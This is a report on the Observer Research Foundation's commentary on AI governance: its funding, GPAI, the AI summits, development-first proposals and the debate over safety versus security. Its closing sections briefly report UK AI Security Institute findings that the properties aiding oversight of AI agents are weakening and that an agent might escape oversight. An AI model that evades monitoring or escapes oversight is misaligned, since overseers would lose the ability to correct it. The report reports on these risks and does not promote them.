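# The Observer Research Foundation on global AI governance and the AI summits

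## ORF, the Global Partnership on AI and the summits before New Delhi

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi that works on foreign policy, economics, security and technology. In recent years its authors have often written about global AI governance, meaning the declarations, partnerships and meetings through which states try to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments do this through overlapping forums, with no single body in charge. These forums include the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which began in 2020, a series of AI summits that started at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and several processes at the United Nations.

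ORF has no official line on AI, and its authors disagree with one another. Some want AI governance to centre on development and give a larger role to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Others warn that competition between states is weakening commitments on AI safety, which means preventing harm from an AI system's own faults, such as bias or goals its makers did not intend.

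### What ORF is and who pays for it

ORF began in 1990, as India was moving towards economic reform. By its own account, reproduced in ARCH India's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*, it brought leading economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for those reforms. It has since gained affiliates in Washington and the Middle East. ORF America, the Washington affiliate, completed its second year of operation in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. ORF's page on its trustees lists Samir Saran as president of both ORF and ORF Middle East and as a director of ORF America.

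ORF discloses its donors and how much each gave. *Domestic contributions received*, which covers April 2016 to March 2025, lists donations from Reliance Industries, the Indian energy, retail and telecoms conglomerate, in 35 of the 36 quarters. Reliance provides core funding, which ORF can spend on its own running costs, while nearly every other donor pays for projects. In the year to March 2025, Reliance gave ₹225 million, about 61% of the ₹370 million that ORF received from domestic donors. The Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco was second with ₹85 million, and India's Ministry of External Affairs gave about ₹15.5 million. Foreign donors gave about ₹185 million that year, according to ORF's *Foreign contributions received*, so Reliance provided about 40% of the combined total.

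The foreign donors include the Gates and MacArthur foundations, the British Foreign Office and the US State Department. They also include Google and Microsoft, whose products are among those ORF's authors propose to govern. The MacArthur Foundation's page *Observer Research Foundation* lists a $50,000 grant in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

Two people from Reliance also sit on ORF's board. Jagannatha Kumar, chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, is ORF's honorary treasurer, and B. Srinivasan, another trustee, is chief of staff in the office of Reliance's chairman. ORF depends on Reliance, but donor lists can't show whether the company has influenced anything ORF publishes on AI.

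ORF's ties to government are just as open. Sunjoy Joshi, listed as chairman in ORF's 2023 report, spent more than 25 years in the Indian Administrative Service before leaving in 2009. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, ORF organises the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual conference on geopolitics, in partnership with the Ministry of External Affairs. In *Raisina Dialogue 2026*, the High Commission of India, Colombo (2026) called the event "India's flagship conference" and announced that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would open it.

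ORF's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) calls the foundation's analysis independent and non-partisan. Later in the report, Saran writes that ORF "aims to align its research and ideas arenas with the country's goals". A think tank can belong to no party and still share its government's aims, but Saran's statement matters when ORF writes about India's own diplomacy, as it often does in its work on AI.

### Commentator and participant

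ORF also helps to run the meetings its authors write about. In 2023, when India held the presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, ORF was the secretariat of Think20, the network of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20. Saran chaired the secretariat. A separate core group, chaired by Sujan Chinoy of the defence institute MP-IDSA, also helped direct the process, according to T20 India (2023). By ORF's count, Think20 produced more than 300 policy briefs by over 1,000 authors that year, nearly twice as many briefs as under any other presidency, and held over 60 events. In March 2023 ORF also hosted an official side event at a meeting of the G20 sherpas, the officials who negotiate for their leaders, with India's G20 Secretariat and the UN's office in India.

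In the autumn of 2025, before the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, ORF and Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment, organised a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi with a research group at Oxford University. India's IT ministry made it an official pre-summit event. Attendees included both the Indian government's principal scientific adviser and the head of its AI programme, as well as representatives of the UK AI Safety Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Participants discussed safety, social uses of AI and the future of work, and named caste-based bias as an often overlooked problem.

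The organisers expected the findings to inform discussions of what the summit would produce, but it is hard to trace from outside how far they did. ORF held other pre-summit meetings and reported on them just before the summit (ORF, 2026). It therefore writes about New Delhi with unusual access and has some stake in the summit going well.

### How GPAI worked and who belonged to it

GPAI was an earlier and more formal attempt at cooperation between governments and specialists from outside government. It started in June 2020 with 15 members, including India, and had 29 by 2023. Ministers sat on a Ministerial Council, with an Executive Council and a Steering Committee below it, and a Multistakeholder Expert Group worked through smaller groups. According to the rules published by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, outsiders could attend some meetings as observers and speak if the chair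 invited them, but they had no part in decisions.

The partnership produced research and advice but no binding rules. Some of this work was of obvious interest to poorer countries. Swarajya's *As New Chair of the Global Partnership on AI, India Can Help* highlights a drug discovery project whose working group found that the market neglects health needs that are not profitable enough.

Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted "merely four" Global South countries, including India, among GPAI's 29 members. The Hindu noted that China was not a member. GPAI also had close links to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, well before the two merged. The programme of a 2023 session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) lists the head of GPAI's secretariat as an OECD official.

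### India's turn in the chair

Accounts of India's role disagree about dates, mainly because writers use "chair" for two different positions. India put itself forward to lead GPAI's council and became incoming chair in November 2022. It hosted the annual summit in New Delhi on 12–14 December 2023, then served as lead chair in 2024. In a foreword to GPAI's report on a meeting of 3–4 July 2024, an Indian minister writes that India had just completed six months as council chair, which confirms this order.

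The distinction affects the one ORF article that deals directly with the subject. *India's Chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI* dates India's chairing from November 2022, about when India also took up the G20 presidency. It argues that the two roles together gave New Delhi an "unprecedented opportunity" to lead on emerging technology, and that it would be prudent to coordinate the talent and resources of both. That is a sensible plan for an incoming chair, but India never led both bodies at once, because its G20 presidency ended in November 2023, a month before its term as GPAI's lead chair began.

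At the December 2023 summit, 28 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial declaration known as the New Delhi Declaration. Governments adopted a different declaration of the same name at the February 2026 AI summit. Two Indian publishers of exam-preparation material summarised the 2023 declaration. Chronicle India's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts 'New Delhi Declaration'* stresses the commitment to responsible AI rooted in democratic values and human rights. Vajiram & Ravi's *GPAI Summit 2023* reports that members adopted the declaration unanimously, and emphasises reducing risks from AI systems and equitable access to AI resources. The ministers also insisted on GPAI's "unique and independent identity", in the words of GPAI's later report.

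India wanted to use its year leading GPAI to bring more of the Global South into the conversation, pool expertise and widen access to AI systems, according to the Research Data Alliance's *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*. The main institutional result was a merger in July 2024, when GPAI's members agreed in New Delhi to form an integrated partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The partnership began with 44 countries.

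Indian officials presented this as proof of India's leadership. It is hard to reconcile with the independence that ministers had stressed seven months earlier, and at first it did little to balance the membership. The 44 members were GPAI's existing countries plus the rest of the OECD, so the merger added only countries that were already in the OECD. Developing countries could join later if they committed to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which most of them had not helped write.

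### The Think20 case for the G20

In June 2023, while India was still preparing to host GPAI, the Think20 brief *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, 2023) argued for a different forum, the G20. Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman wrote from the Data Economy Policy Hub, the World Benchmarking Alliance and the Middle East Institute, not ORF. The brief is easy to mistake for an ORF paper because ORF ran the Think20 secretariat and Boston Global Forum links to a copy on ORF's website.

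Ahmed and colleagues start from the premise that China, the European Union and the United States shape AI governance to suit themselves. Each wants control of infrastructure and supply chains and tries to spread its values and technical standards abroad. As a result, countries in the Global South face a patchwork of rules that takes little account of their needs, though they may be more exposed to harm from AI and less likely to share in the profits. Ahmed and colleagues argue that existing international initiatives don't correct this because they lack binding powers and overlook the expertise of people from the South. They credit GPAI with a focus on ethics, inclusion and human rights, but add that it is fairly new and its impact is not yet known.

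The G20 appeals to them because it has got countries with clashing interests to act together before. They cite its Financial Stability Board and its work with the OECD on tax avoidance by multinational companies. They want it to set up a coordinating committee for AI and data governance, an idea others had already put to the G20. Besides G20 members, the committee would include regional bodies such as the African Union Commission, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Its Global South Working Group would fund research partnerships and scholarships, give technical help and make sure that people from the Global South had a say while standards were still in draft. They also propose a Global AI Knowledge Hub for sharing research and policy advice.

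The proposal is more concrete than most calls for inclusion because it specifies who should sit where and at what stage. Its weak point is enforcement. Ahmed and colleagues fault other initiatives for having no binding mechanisms, yet their comparison of institutions lists the G20's "limited ability to enforce policies across member states" as a drawback. A new committee would have the same limitation. It could change who helps write the rules, but it would still need the United States, China and the European Union to follow them voluntarily.

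### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

By the end of 2023 governments had a third venue, the AI summits. These had no fixed membership or charter, and each host set the agenda. ORF describes the emphasis shifting from safety and regulation in the early meetings to the actions people were taking to build and govern AI, and then to AI's impact, the theme for New Delhi. The title of a Carnegie study, *From Safety to Impact* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), describes much the same shift.

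The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Gulf News' *The Bletchley Declaration and the Future of AI* lists the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among them, so the summit, unlike GPAI, included China. ORF's closest response in time came from a roundtable it held three weeks later with 25 people from business, think tanks and academia. The resulting report, *AI Governance in India* by Sharma, Sarma and colleagues, mentions Bletchley only in passing, as one of several international calls for collaborative development with safeguards. It warns that too much harmonisation of approaches and standards could leave particular contexts unrecognised,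 and that India and other Global South countries need to address problems such as AI bias in their own contexts. The warning applies to any single set of global rules, though the report does not direct it at Bletchley.

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as stated goals. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments for their frontier models. India joined the ministerial statement. Mohanty (2024), writing for Carnegie India, cited this and India's signing of the Bletchley Declaration as reasons for India to set up its own AI safety institute. None of the titles in ORF's listing of its articles on AI regulation mentions Seoul or Bletchley.

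France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers wanted to move from discussing risks to practical steps, including AI in the public interest and wider access to the technology. About 60 countries and international bodies, including India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The title of an article on ORF's website raised the question of whether the summit had been a missed opportunity.

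## The case for putting development and inclusion first

ORF made its fullest case for putting development first in February 2026, just before the AI summit in New Delhi. In *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) summarised the main points from 22 events that ORF and its partners held between August 2025 and January 2026. They argue that AI governance should start from what developing countries need from the technology, and cover access to computing power, data and skills as well as rules for AI systems. They treat safety as one concern among several, whereas the Bletchley summit had put it first.

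### The events behind the report

Eight of the events took place in India, seven in the United States and Europe, and seven in Africa and the Gulf. Participants in Nagpur discussed the energy and water that data centres use, those in Kolkata discussed AI tools for teachers, and those in Geneva discussed cyberattacks involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

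ORF's partners included Indian universities, Carnegie India, and think tanks in Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Indian government partnered on four events, two through its Ministry of External Affairs and two through its diplomatic missions in Geneva and Paris. The Reliance Foundation, which belongs to the same group as ORF's largest donor, partnered on two others. *Secure Frontiers Shared Futures*, published by ORF Middle East, describes the Abu Dhabi meeting as an official pre-summit dialogue held in partnership with the summit.

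Yadav and colleagues grouped the discussions under seven themes, drew seven recommendations from them and listed each event's main points in an annex. They do not say how many people attended or how they chose which remarks to include. They record far more agreement than disagreement.

ECES (2025), the Egyptian economics institute that co-hosted the Cairo session of November 2025, published its own account of the meeting. Attendance was by invitation. ECES names eight speakers and moderators, and half of them came from ORF or the Indian government: ORF's president Samir Saran, the report's co-author Anirban Sarma, India's ambassador to Egypt and a senior official from India's IT ministry. Yadav and colleagues write that the Cairo meeting proposed two international funds for AI. Neither fund appears among the recommendations that ECES published, though someone may well have proposed them informally.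 Those recommendations mostly concern what a country can do for itself, such as drawing up a national plan with protected funding. They also include "strict oversight" of AI in health, justice and finance.

The report is decent evidence of what the people ORF and its partners invited thought worth saying before the summit, but it can't establish what the Global South wants. None of the events took place in Latin America or Southeast Asia, and Egypt and South Africa were the only African countries to host any. Other organisations from these regions also rank their concerns differently. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, an African contribution to the UN's talks, lists safe and trustworthy AI first among its priorities, citing deepfakes, threats to elections and gender-based violence. Building capacity comes after that.

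### The argument

The argument begins with developing countries' dependence on foreign AI. Their people generate data, companies elsewhere train models on it, and those companies' home countries keep most of the profit and strategic advantage. Developing countries then buy the finished products. Yadav and colleagues warn that without regulation such countries could become "mere data suppliers" that rely on foreign models and platforms. Participants in Johannesburg added that competition between American and Chinese AI could sideline countries that neither produce advanced models nor buy enough of them to matter as customers.

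Participants in Barcelona and Johannesburg warned against importing whole regulatory templates from other countries, and wanted rules to take account of what smaller firms can manage. Start-ups usually lack the legal department that a large company has to deal with a long rulebook. A rule also does little good in a country that has nobody to enforce it. The participants preferred rules that apply to particular uses of AI and are proportionate to the harm each use actually causes. A tool that advises farmers when to sow and a tool that reads chest X-rays may run on the same model, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

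If no universal standard fits, each country has to check AI systems against its own conditions. To do that, it needs local data to test on, computers to run the tests, and people who understand both the technology and the field in which others will use it. A country without these things can't govern AI in any meaningful sense, so access to them belongs in AI governance. Yadav and colleagues leave this argument largely unstated, but it makes the position more than a request for aid.

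Setting separate rules for each use of AI demands more of a regulator than copying a single standard, so this approach is hardest for the governments with the least capacity. Adopting an existing foreign standard might protect people sooner, even if it fits poorly.

### What Yadav and colleagues recommend

Yadav and colleagues want government rules to favour trust and resilience over fixed compliance checklists. They recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. They are stricter about data, and want countries to pass data protection laws that spell out what consent a company needs before it trains a model on personal data. These laws should also cover newer kinds of data, such as synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data.

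Three of the recommendations concern what a country needs in order to use AI well:

- Training should reach beyond specialist engineers to people who know a field such as health or agriculture and can learn to work with AI. Teachers need particular investment, since they will do most of the training.
- Countries should build AI on open digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that India has developed, so that smaller firms can compete with established ones.
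- Governments should plan data centres together with electricity and water supplies. They should consider renewable energy and small nuclear reactors, and use AI to help manage the grids that it strains.

The remaining two are about strategy. India should use its large, varied population to test AI applications, then export the ones that work to other developing countries. Middle powers such as India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa should form coalitions with the rest of the Global South to set standards, develop applications together and secure supply chains. Yadav and colleagues reason that the United States tends to control advanced computing while China largely controls the critical minerals that electronics need, so either could limit what other countries can build.

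Some of this advice conflicts. Yadav and colleagues object when foreign companies treat people in the Global South as a source of data, but they also want India to become a "living AI laboratory" for products to sell abroad. Any difference between the two would depend on whether people consent, who is liable when a trial goes wrong, and whether participants share in the gains. The report covers consent for training data but has little on liability or sharing the gains.

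### Who would check the systems

India already has some experience of regulating individual uses of AI. Anulekha Nandi (2025), an ORF fellow, described it in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. India has so far preferred to apply existing laws to AI instead of passing a general AI law, and regulators in each sector fill in the detail. In 2019 the securities regulator began requiring firms to report the AI tools they offer or use, and in 2024 it consulted on making them responsible for what those tools produce. In December 2023 the IT ministry responded to deepfakes of female celebrities through its existing rules on the liability of online platforms.

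The government's proposed 2025 guidelines add technical tools to these legal ones, and its AI programme is funding some of them, including software for finding and reducing bias. The guidelines also propose a committee to coordinate ministries, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents. Nandi supports the general approach but thinks it overlooks the people who would have to make it work. If a bank says its lending model is fair, someone needs the skill to test that claim, an agreed method and a reason to report the result honestly. Nandi therefore wants India to develop a profession of AI auditors, with common standards and legal liability for the auditors. They could start from a standard that India's telecoms department issued in 2023 for rating the fairness of AI systems. The central and state governments would also need more expertise of their own.

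Nandi thus fills a gap in the February 2026 report, which calls for checks suited to each context without explaining who would carry them out. Paying for the checks would be difficult, because Nandi asks for "tangible investments" in oversight but also wants AI governance to avoid further burdening public spending in a country with many other needs. Companies could pay for their own audits, as they do for audits of their accounts. The expense would be hardest on small firms, so Nandi suggests fitting the requirements to a firm's size and capacity.

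### How DPI and AI are meant to improve each other

The recommendation on DPI is based on the idea that public digital systems produce good data for AI, and that AI makes those systems better. Participants discussed this most fully at a meeting in Dubai on 27 January 2026, covered in ORF Middle East's *The DPI Exchange*. India's best-known systems are Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people move money between bank accounts through a choice of apps. Nanyang Technological University's *How compatible is the India Stack in Africa?* reports that more than 1.4 billion Aadhaar numbers have been issued and that UPI handled 21.6 billion payments in December 2025.

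Payment fraud shows how the two could work together. When a customer pays a shopkeeper through UPI, the system records the payment in a standard format, whichever bank or app the customer uses. If the customer later reports a fraud, the bank can mark that payment. A developer can train a model on the marked and unmarked records to recognise patterns that often go with fraud, such as a new account suddenly receiving many small sums. The model scores new payments as they happen, and the bank stops or queries the suspicious ones. UPI's size helps, because even if only one payment in a million were fraudulent, the payments made in December 2025 would have included more than 21,000 examples. With less fraud, more people trust and use the system, which produces more data.

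AI could also bring in people whom the system now leaves out. Someone who can't read the language of a payments app could speak to it instead. Participants in Dubai cited Indian voice tools of this kind.

The fraud example works well because payment records share a format and victims usually report their losses. Much other public data has neither advantage. *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* (Nandi and Yadav, 2024), an earlier ORF paper, found that India has plenty of data but lacks well-annotated local datasets. Different institutions hold the data in different forms, and preparing it for use is expensive. A hospital scan, for example, becomes much more useful for training once a doctor has labelled it. DPI can standardise how hospitals store and share scans, but doctors would still need to spend time labelling them.

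Fair consent is also harder to obtain when people can't avoid the infrastructure. Someone who needs a digital identity to collect a benefit can't realistically refuse to share data. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group, warns in *Steering DPI & AI Innovation Towards Public Value Maximisation* that joining AI to digital infrastructure without democratic participation could produce "intelligence without accountability". This criticism comes from inside the country that ORF presents as the model. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argue in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that some of the damage has already happened. They point to automated welfare systems that have locked people out of benefits with little accountability.

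### Two funds and a forum

DPI can supply some of the data that AI needs, but not the computing power. Yadav and colleagues attribute two funds to the Cairo meeting, a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, which would support AI development in the Global South. The funds were meant to stop rich countries and established companies from monopolising computing capacity and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products.

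Yadav and colleagues don't say how large the funds should be, who would pay into them or who would decide how to spend the money. Those choices would largely determine what the funds achieved. An infrastructure fund that bought time on American cloud services would help researchers straight away, but it would send money to the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. One that built data centres would take years and need reliable electricity. A language fund faces a similar choice. Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether the summit's interest in linguistic diversity will support local alternatives or just help the dominant companies reach more customers.

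The proposal for an AI Transparency Forum came from the Johannesburg meeting, which ORF held with the South African Institute of International Affairs. Participants modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the 2023 Think20 brief also cited as a G20 success. The Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks to the financial system, agree on standards that are not legally binding and review one another's progress in adopting them. A similar AI forum might agree on what developers should disclose about their models, then review whether each member had put the agreement into practice.

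The comparison has limits. Financial regulators can already inspect the banks they supervise, while few governments have comparable access to AI companies. The Board also draws most of its members from the G20, and South Africa is the only African country among them. A forum with the same membership would exclude most of the countries the proposal is supposed to help.

### Can India lead without building the best models?

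Yadav and colleagues think India should become the world's "use-case capital", a label they take from India's IT ministry, instead of competing in "a frontier model race it need not win". They reason that India has so many languages, industries and income levels that a product which succeeds there might well succeed elsewhere.

That is plausible for some products, but success in India doesn't guarantee that a product will work elsewhere. A farming app that works in Bihar may handle poor connections and several languages, but it hasn't been tested with Kenyan soils or land law, and it may depend on Indian systems such as Aadhaar or UPI. Participants in Dubai wanted African economies to shape their own digital systems instead of importing designs, and an Indian system would also be an import. Deshmukh and colleagues add that the Global South is diverse and its members have competing interests.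 Rwanda and Nigeria, for instance, also present themselves as places to scale AI products, while India sells software platforms to other developing countries.

Their more serious objection concerns dependence on large technology firms. They ask whether Indian start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies" that control computing power and foundation models. They cite OpenAI's programme for educators, Anthropic's plans for Indian languages and agriculture, and Google's use of India to test and refine its models. In their view, such arrangements make India a place where foreign companies adapt and spread their products but give it little say over them. A supplier with that much control could raise prices, withdraw access or keep most of the profit.

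ORF's own authors had seen the risk. In 2024, Nandi and Yadav observed that investors rarely fund the lengthy data collection that an Indian foundation model would need, so start-ups build on existing models. They also noted a reliance on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. They recommended "collaborative self-reliance", which means using what the global market offers while building national capacity.

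By late 2026 the danger from high prices looked smaller. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

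The decline in price slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about five-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and a school system would still have to pay for staff, testing and local adaptation. But a country that can wait a year for a given level of ability will usually get it for a small fraction of the original price, which suits a strategy built on deployment.

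Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk that a supplier will cut off access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A year earlier, participants at ORF's event in Menlo Park, California, had discussed a widening gap between open and proprietary models. Raschka's figures show no steady widening, with lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

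Other measures are less favourable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A delay of several months hardly matters for most of the uses ORF's participants discussed, such as help for teachers. It matters more to a bank or power company defending itself against attackers with the latest tools.

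Open weights also give India less control than the name suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. Users can therefore run and adapt these models but can't rebuild them. India could keep any model it had already downloaded, but new ones would depend on decisions in other countries. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 but decided against it. The best open model comes from China, which is awkward for an Indian government that has banned many Chinese apps on security grounds. The largest models also still need advanced chips, which the United States has already kept from China through export controls.

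The late-2026 figures therefore support part of the claim. India can get capable AI at a low price without winning the frontier race, but Kenya and Vietnam can use the same cheap models. This wide access strengthens the case for inclusion but gives India no particular advantage. Any Indian lead would have to come from its data, its customers and its experience of making systems work at scale.

India built UPI as an open payments system, yet two American-owned services, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate it, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out. Cheap or open models wouldn't prevent the same outcome in AI, since a company can dominate a market through its hold on customers without owning the underlying technology. Yadav and colleagues recommend open infrastructure as a defence against concentration, but none of their seven recommendations deals with competition law.

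## The warning that safety is being traded away

Siddharth Yadav, who co-wrote the February 2026 report, had been gloomier about AI governance 11 months earlier. In *AI safety on the chopping block*, which ORF published on 17 March 2025 and ORF Middle East republished, Yadav argued that the drive to win the AI race was overriding commitments to responsible innovation and international cooperation. Megha Shrivastava, a fellow at ORF America, made a related complaint about the Paris summit.

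Yadav apparently believes both that safety is being traded away and that development should come first, and these warnings did not come from opponents of putting development first. A month after Yadav's article, Yadav and Sarma (2025) addressed recommendations to two American science bodies in *U.S. AI Action Plan*. They described the US administration as seeking leadership in AI through deregulation. Yadav and Sarma were also co-authors in 2026.

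### How Yadav separates safety from security

Yadav distinguishes AI safety from AI security by where a risk starts and whether anyone intends it. AI safety deals with unintended harm from within a system, even one that is secure and meets its developers' goals. It covers problems such as biased training data and gaps between a system's intended use and what it does. AI security means protecting the system, its components and anything that depends on it from outside threats. It is a safety problem if a hiring model rejects qualified women because it learned from a company's past decisions, and a security problem if a criminal tricks the model into revealing applicants' details.

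Yadav thinks governments should ideally pursue both safety and security but sees why they lean towards security. Security rules are quicker to put in place, because governments can start by enforcing their existing cybersecurity and data protection laws. Safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did before its adoption in 2024. Focusing on security also suits a government that sees AI as a race, since the danger is then foreign technology and the country's own developers face fewer demands.

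The United States is the clearest example. Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Trump issued an executive order that ended the previous administration's approach, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, then stepped down. Britain, which also refused to sign the Paris statement, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

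Yadav calls the EU undecided. The first compliance deadline under the AI Act fell in February 2025, but European leaders in Paris promised more investment and lighter burdens on developers. Other jurisdictions used the EU's data protection law as a template, so Yadav expects its choice on AI to matter well beyond Europe.

Security concerns could also become a barrier to trade. Some people in the West wanted to ban the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on security grounds, although it was much cheaper than Western models and users could run it on their own computers without sending data abroad. The US government was also investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore, in breach of American export controls.

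This account conflates deregulation with security. A government can relax the rules for its own companies without better protecting AI systems, and Vance's remark was an argument for lighter rules. Abiri (2025) distinguishes the two more clearly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight and dominating AI. Abiri argues that national security needs stronger regulation.

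It is also unclear how much of the change is due to rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that some people who promoted the story of a race with China wanted government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. In that case, competition between states was partly an excuse for a policy that companies already wanted.

### The costs he expected

Yadav predicted harm to workers, the environment and international cooperation. He cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the Paris summit, that current general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging markets. He also pointed to Microsoft, which promised in 2020 to become carbon-negative by the end of the decade. Its emissions had instead grown 30% by 2023 because of its investments in AI.

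Both of these harms are better understood as results of racing, not of choosing security over safety as Yadav defines them. A model that replaces a call-centre worker as its buyer intended is neither biased nor misaligned, and a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not its models are safe. The prediction about cooperation follows more directly from that choice. If governments see each other as competitors, they have less reason to keep non-binding promises, and Yadav doubted that "pinky-promises" like the Paris statement would survive the pressure.

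### Why Shrivastava thought Paris fell short

ORF America published Shrivastava's *Paris AI Action Summit* in a series by members of its US-India AI Fellowship. Shrivastava was then a doctoral researcher at the Manipal Academy of Higher Education. ORF's own listing of its work on AI safety does not include the article, but it does include a piece by Raj Shekhar from the same weeks. Its title describes US export controls on AI as "at loggerheads with responsible governance".

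Shrivastava found some things to praise in Paris. India's role as co-chair and next host helped to keep the discussion from becoming purely a contest between the United States and China. The summit also launched Current AI, a partnership to widen access to data and software, with an initial $400 million. But it fell short, in Shrivastava's view, for three reasons:

- Leaders failed to acknowledge how soon powerful and disruptive AI would arrive, and announced national projects instead of acting on guardrails.
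- A divide was emerging between countries that wanted little regulation, led by the United States, and those that wanted stricter rules.
- Renewed optimism about innovation was producing more aggressive national strategies, at the expense of agreement on safety.

The second and third overlap, since both describe governments putting innovation ahead of safety. The first is more distinctive, and others made the same point at the time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned around the summit that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Both men run frontier AI companies and benefit when people take the technology's power seriously, so their forecasts alone were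 weak evidence.

By late 2026 a government body, the AI Security Institute, had provided better evidence. It wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Shrivastava had ended by asking whether safety tools could keep up with the race. The institute found "significant limitations" in current techniques and no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Shrivastava did not specify which guardrails leaders should have adopted in Paris, so it is hard to judge what a better summit would have changed.

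### What governments did next

Yadav's description of Britain as "pro-security" no longer fits well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the renamed AI Security Institute, states that "alignment is not solved" and reports that several properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening. This research is about how models behave, which falls under safety in Yadav's distinction. Burnham has since promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

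Britain seems to have narrowed its idea of safety more than abandoned it. The institute kept its work on loss of control, while Kyle ruled out a role for it in judging bias. That matters for India because of caste-based bias, which came up at ORF's pre-summit dialogue. A country could therefore get useful British advice on whether an AI agent might escape oversight, but little help finding out whether a lending model discriminates.

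The EU has moved partway in the direction Yadav feared. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where biased systems can do serious harm. But the same amendment added a ban on apps that use AI to make fake nude images. The EU has not replaced the delayed safety rules with security ones, and complaints about compliance costs could have contributed as much to the delay as competition with America or China.

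Cooperation has continued, mostly between allies. Britain's AI Security Institute says it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety the next month. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would be a harder test of cooperation, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office also offers the institute's expertise to other countries.

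### Does safety work help development or hold it back?

Yadav's two texts are easy to reconcile if safety work helps poorer countries benefit from AI. But if that work takes money and time they need for other things, putting development first means accepting less safety.

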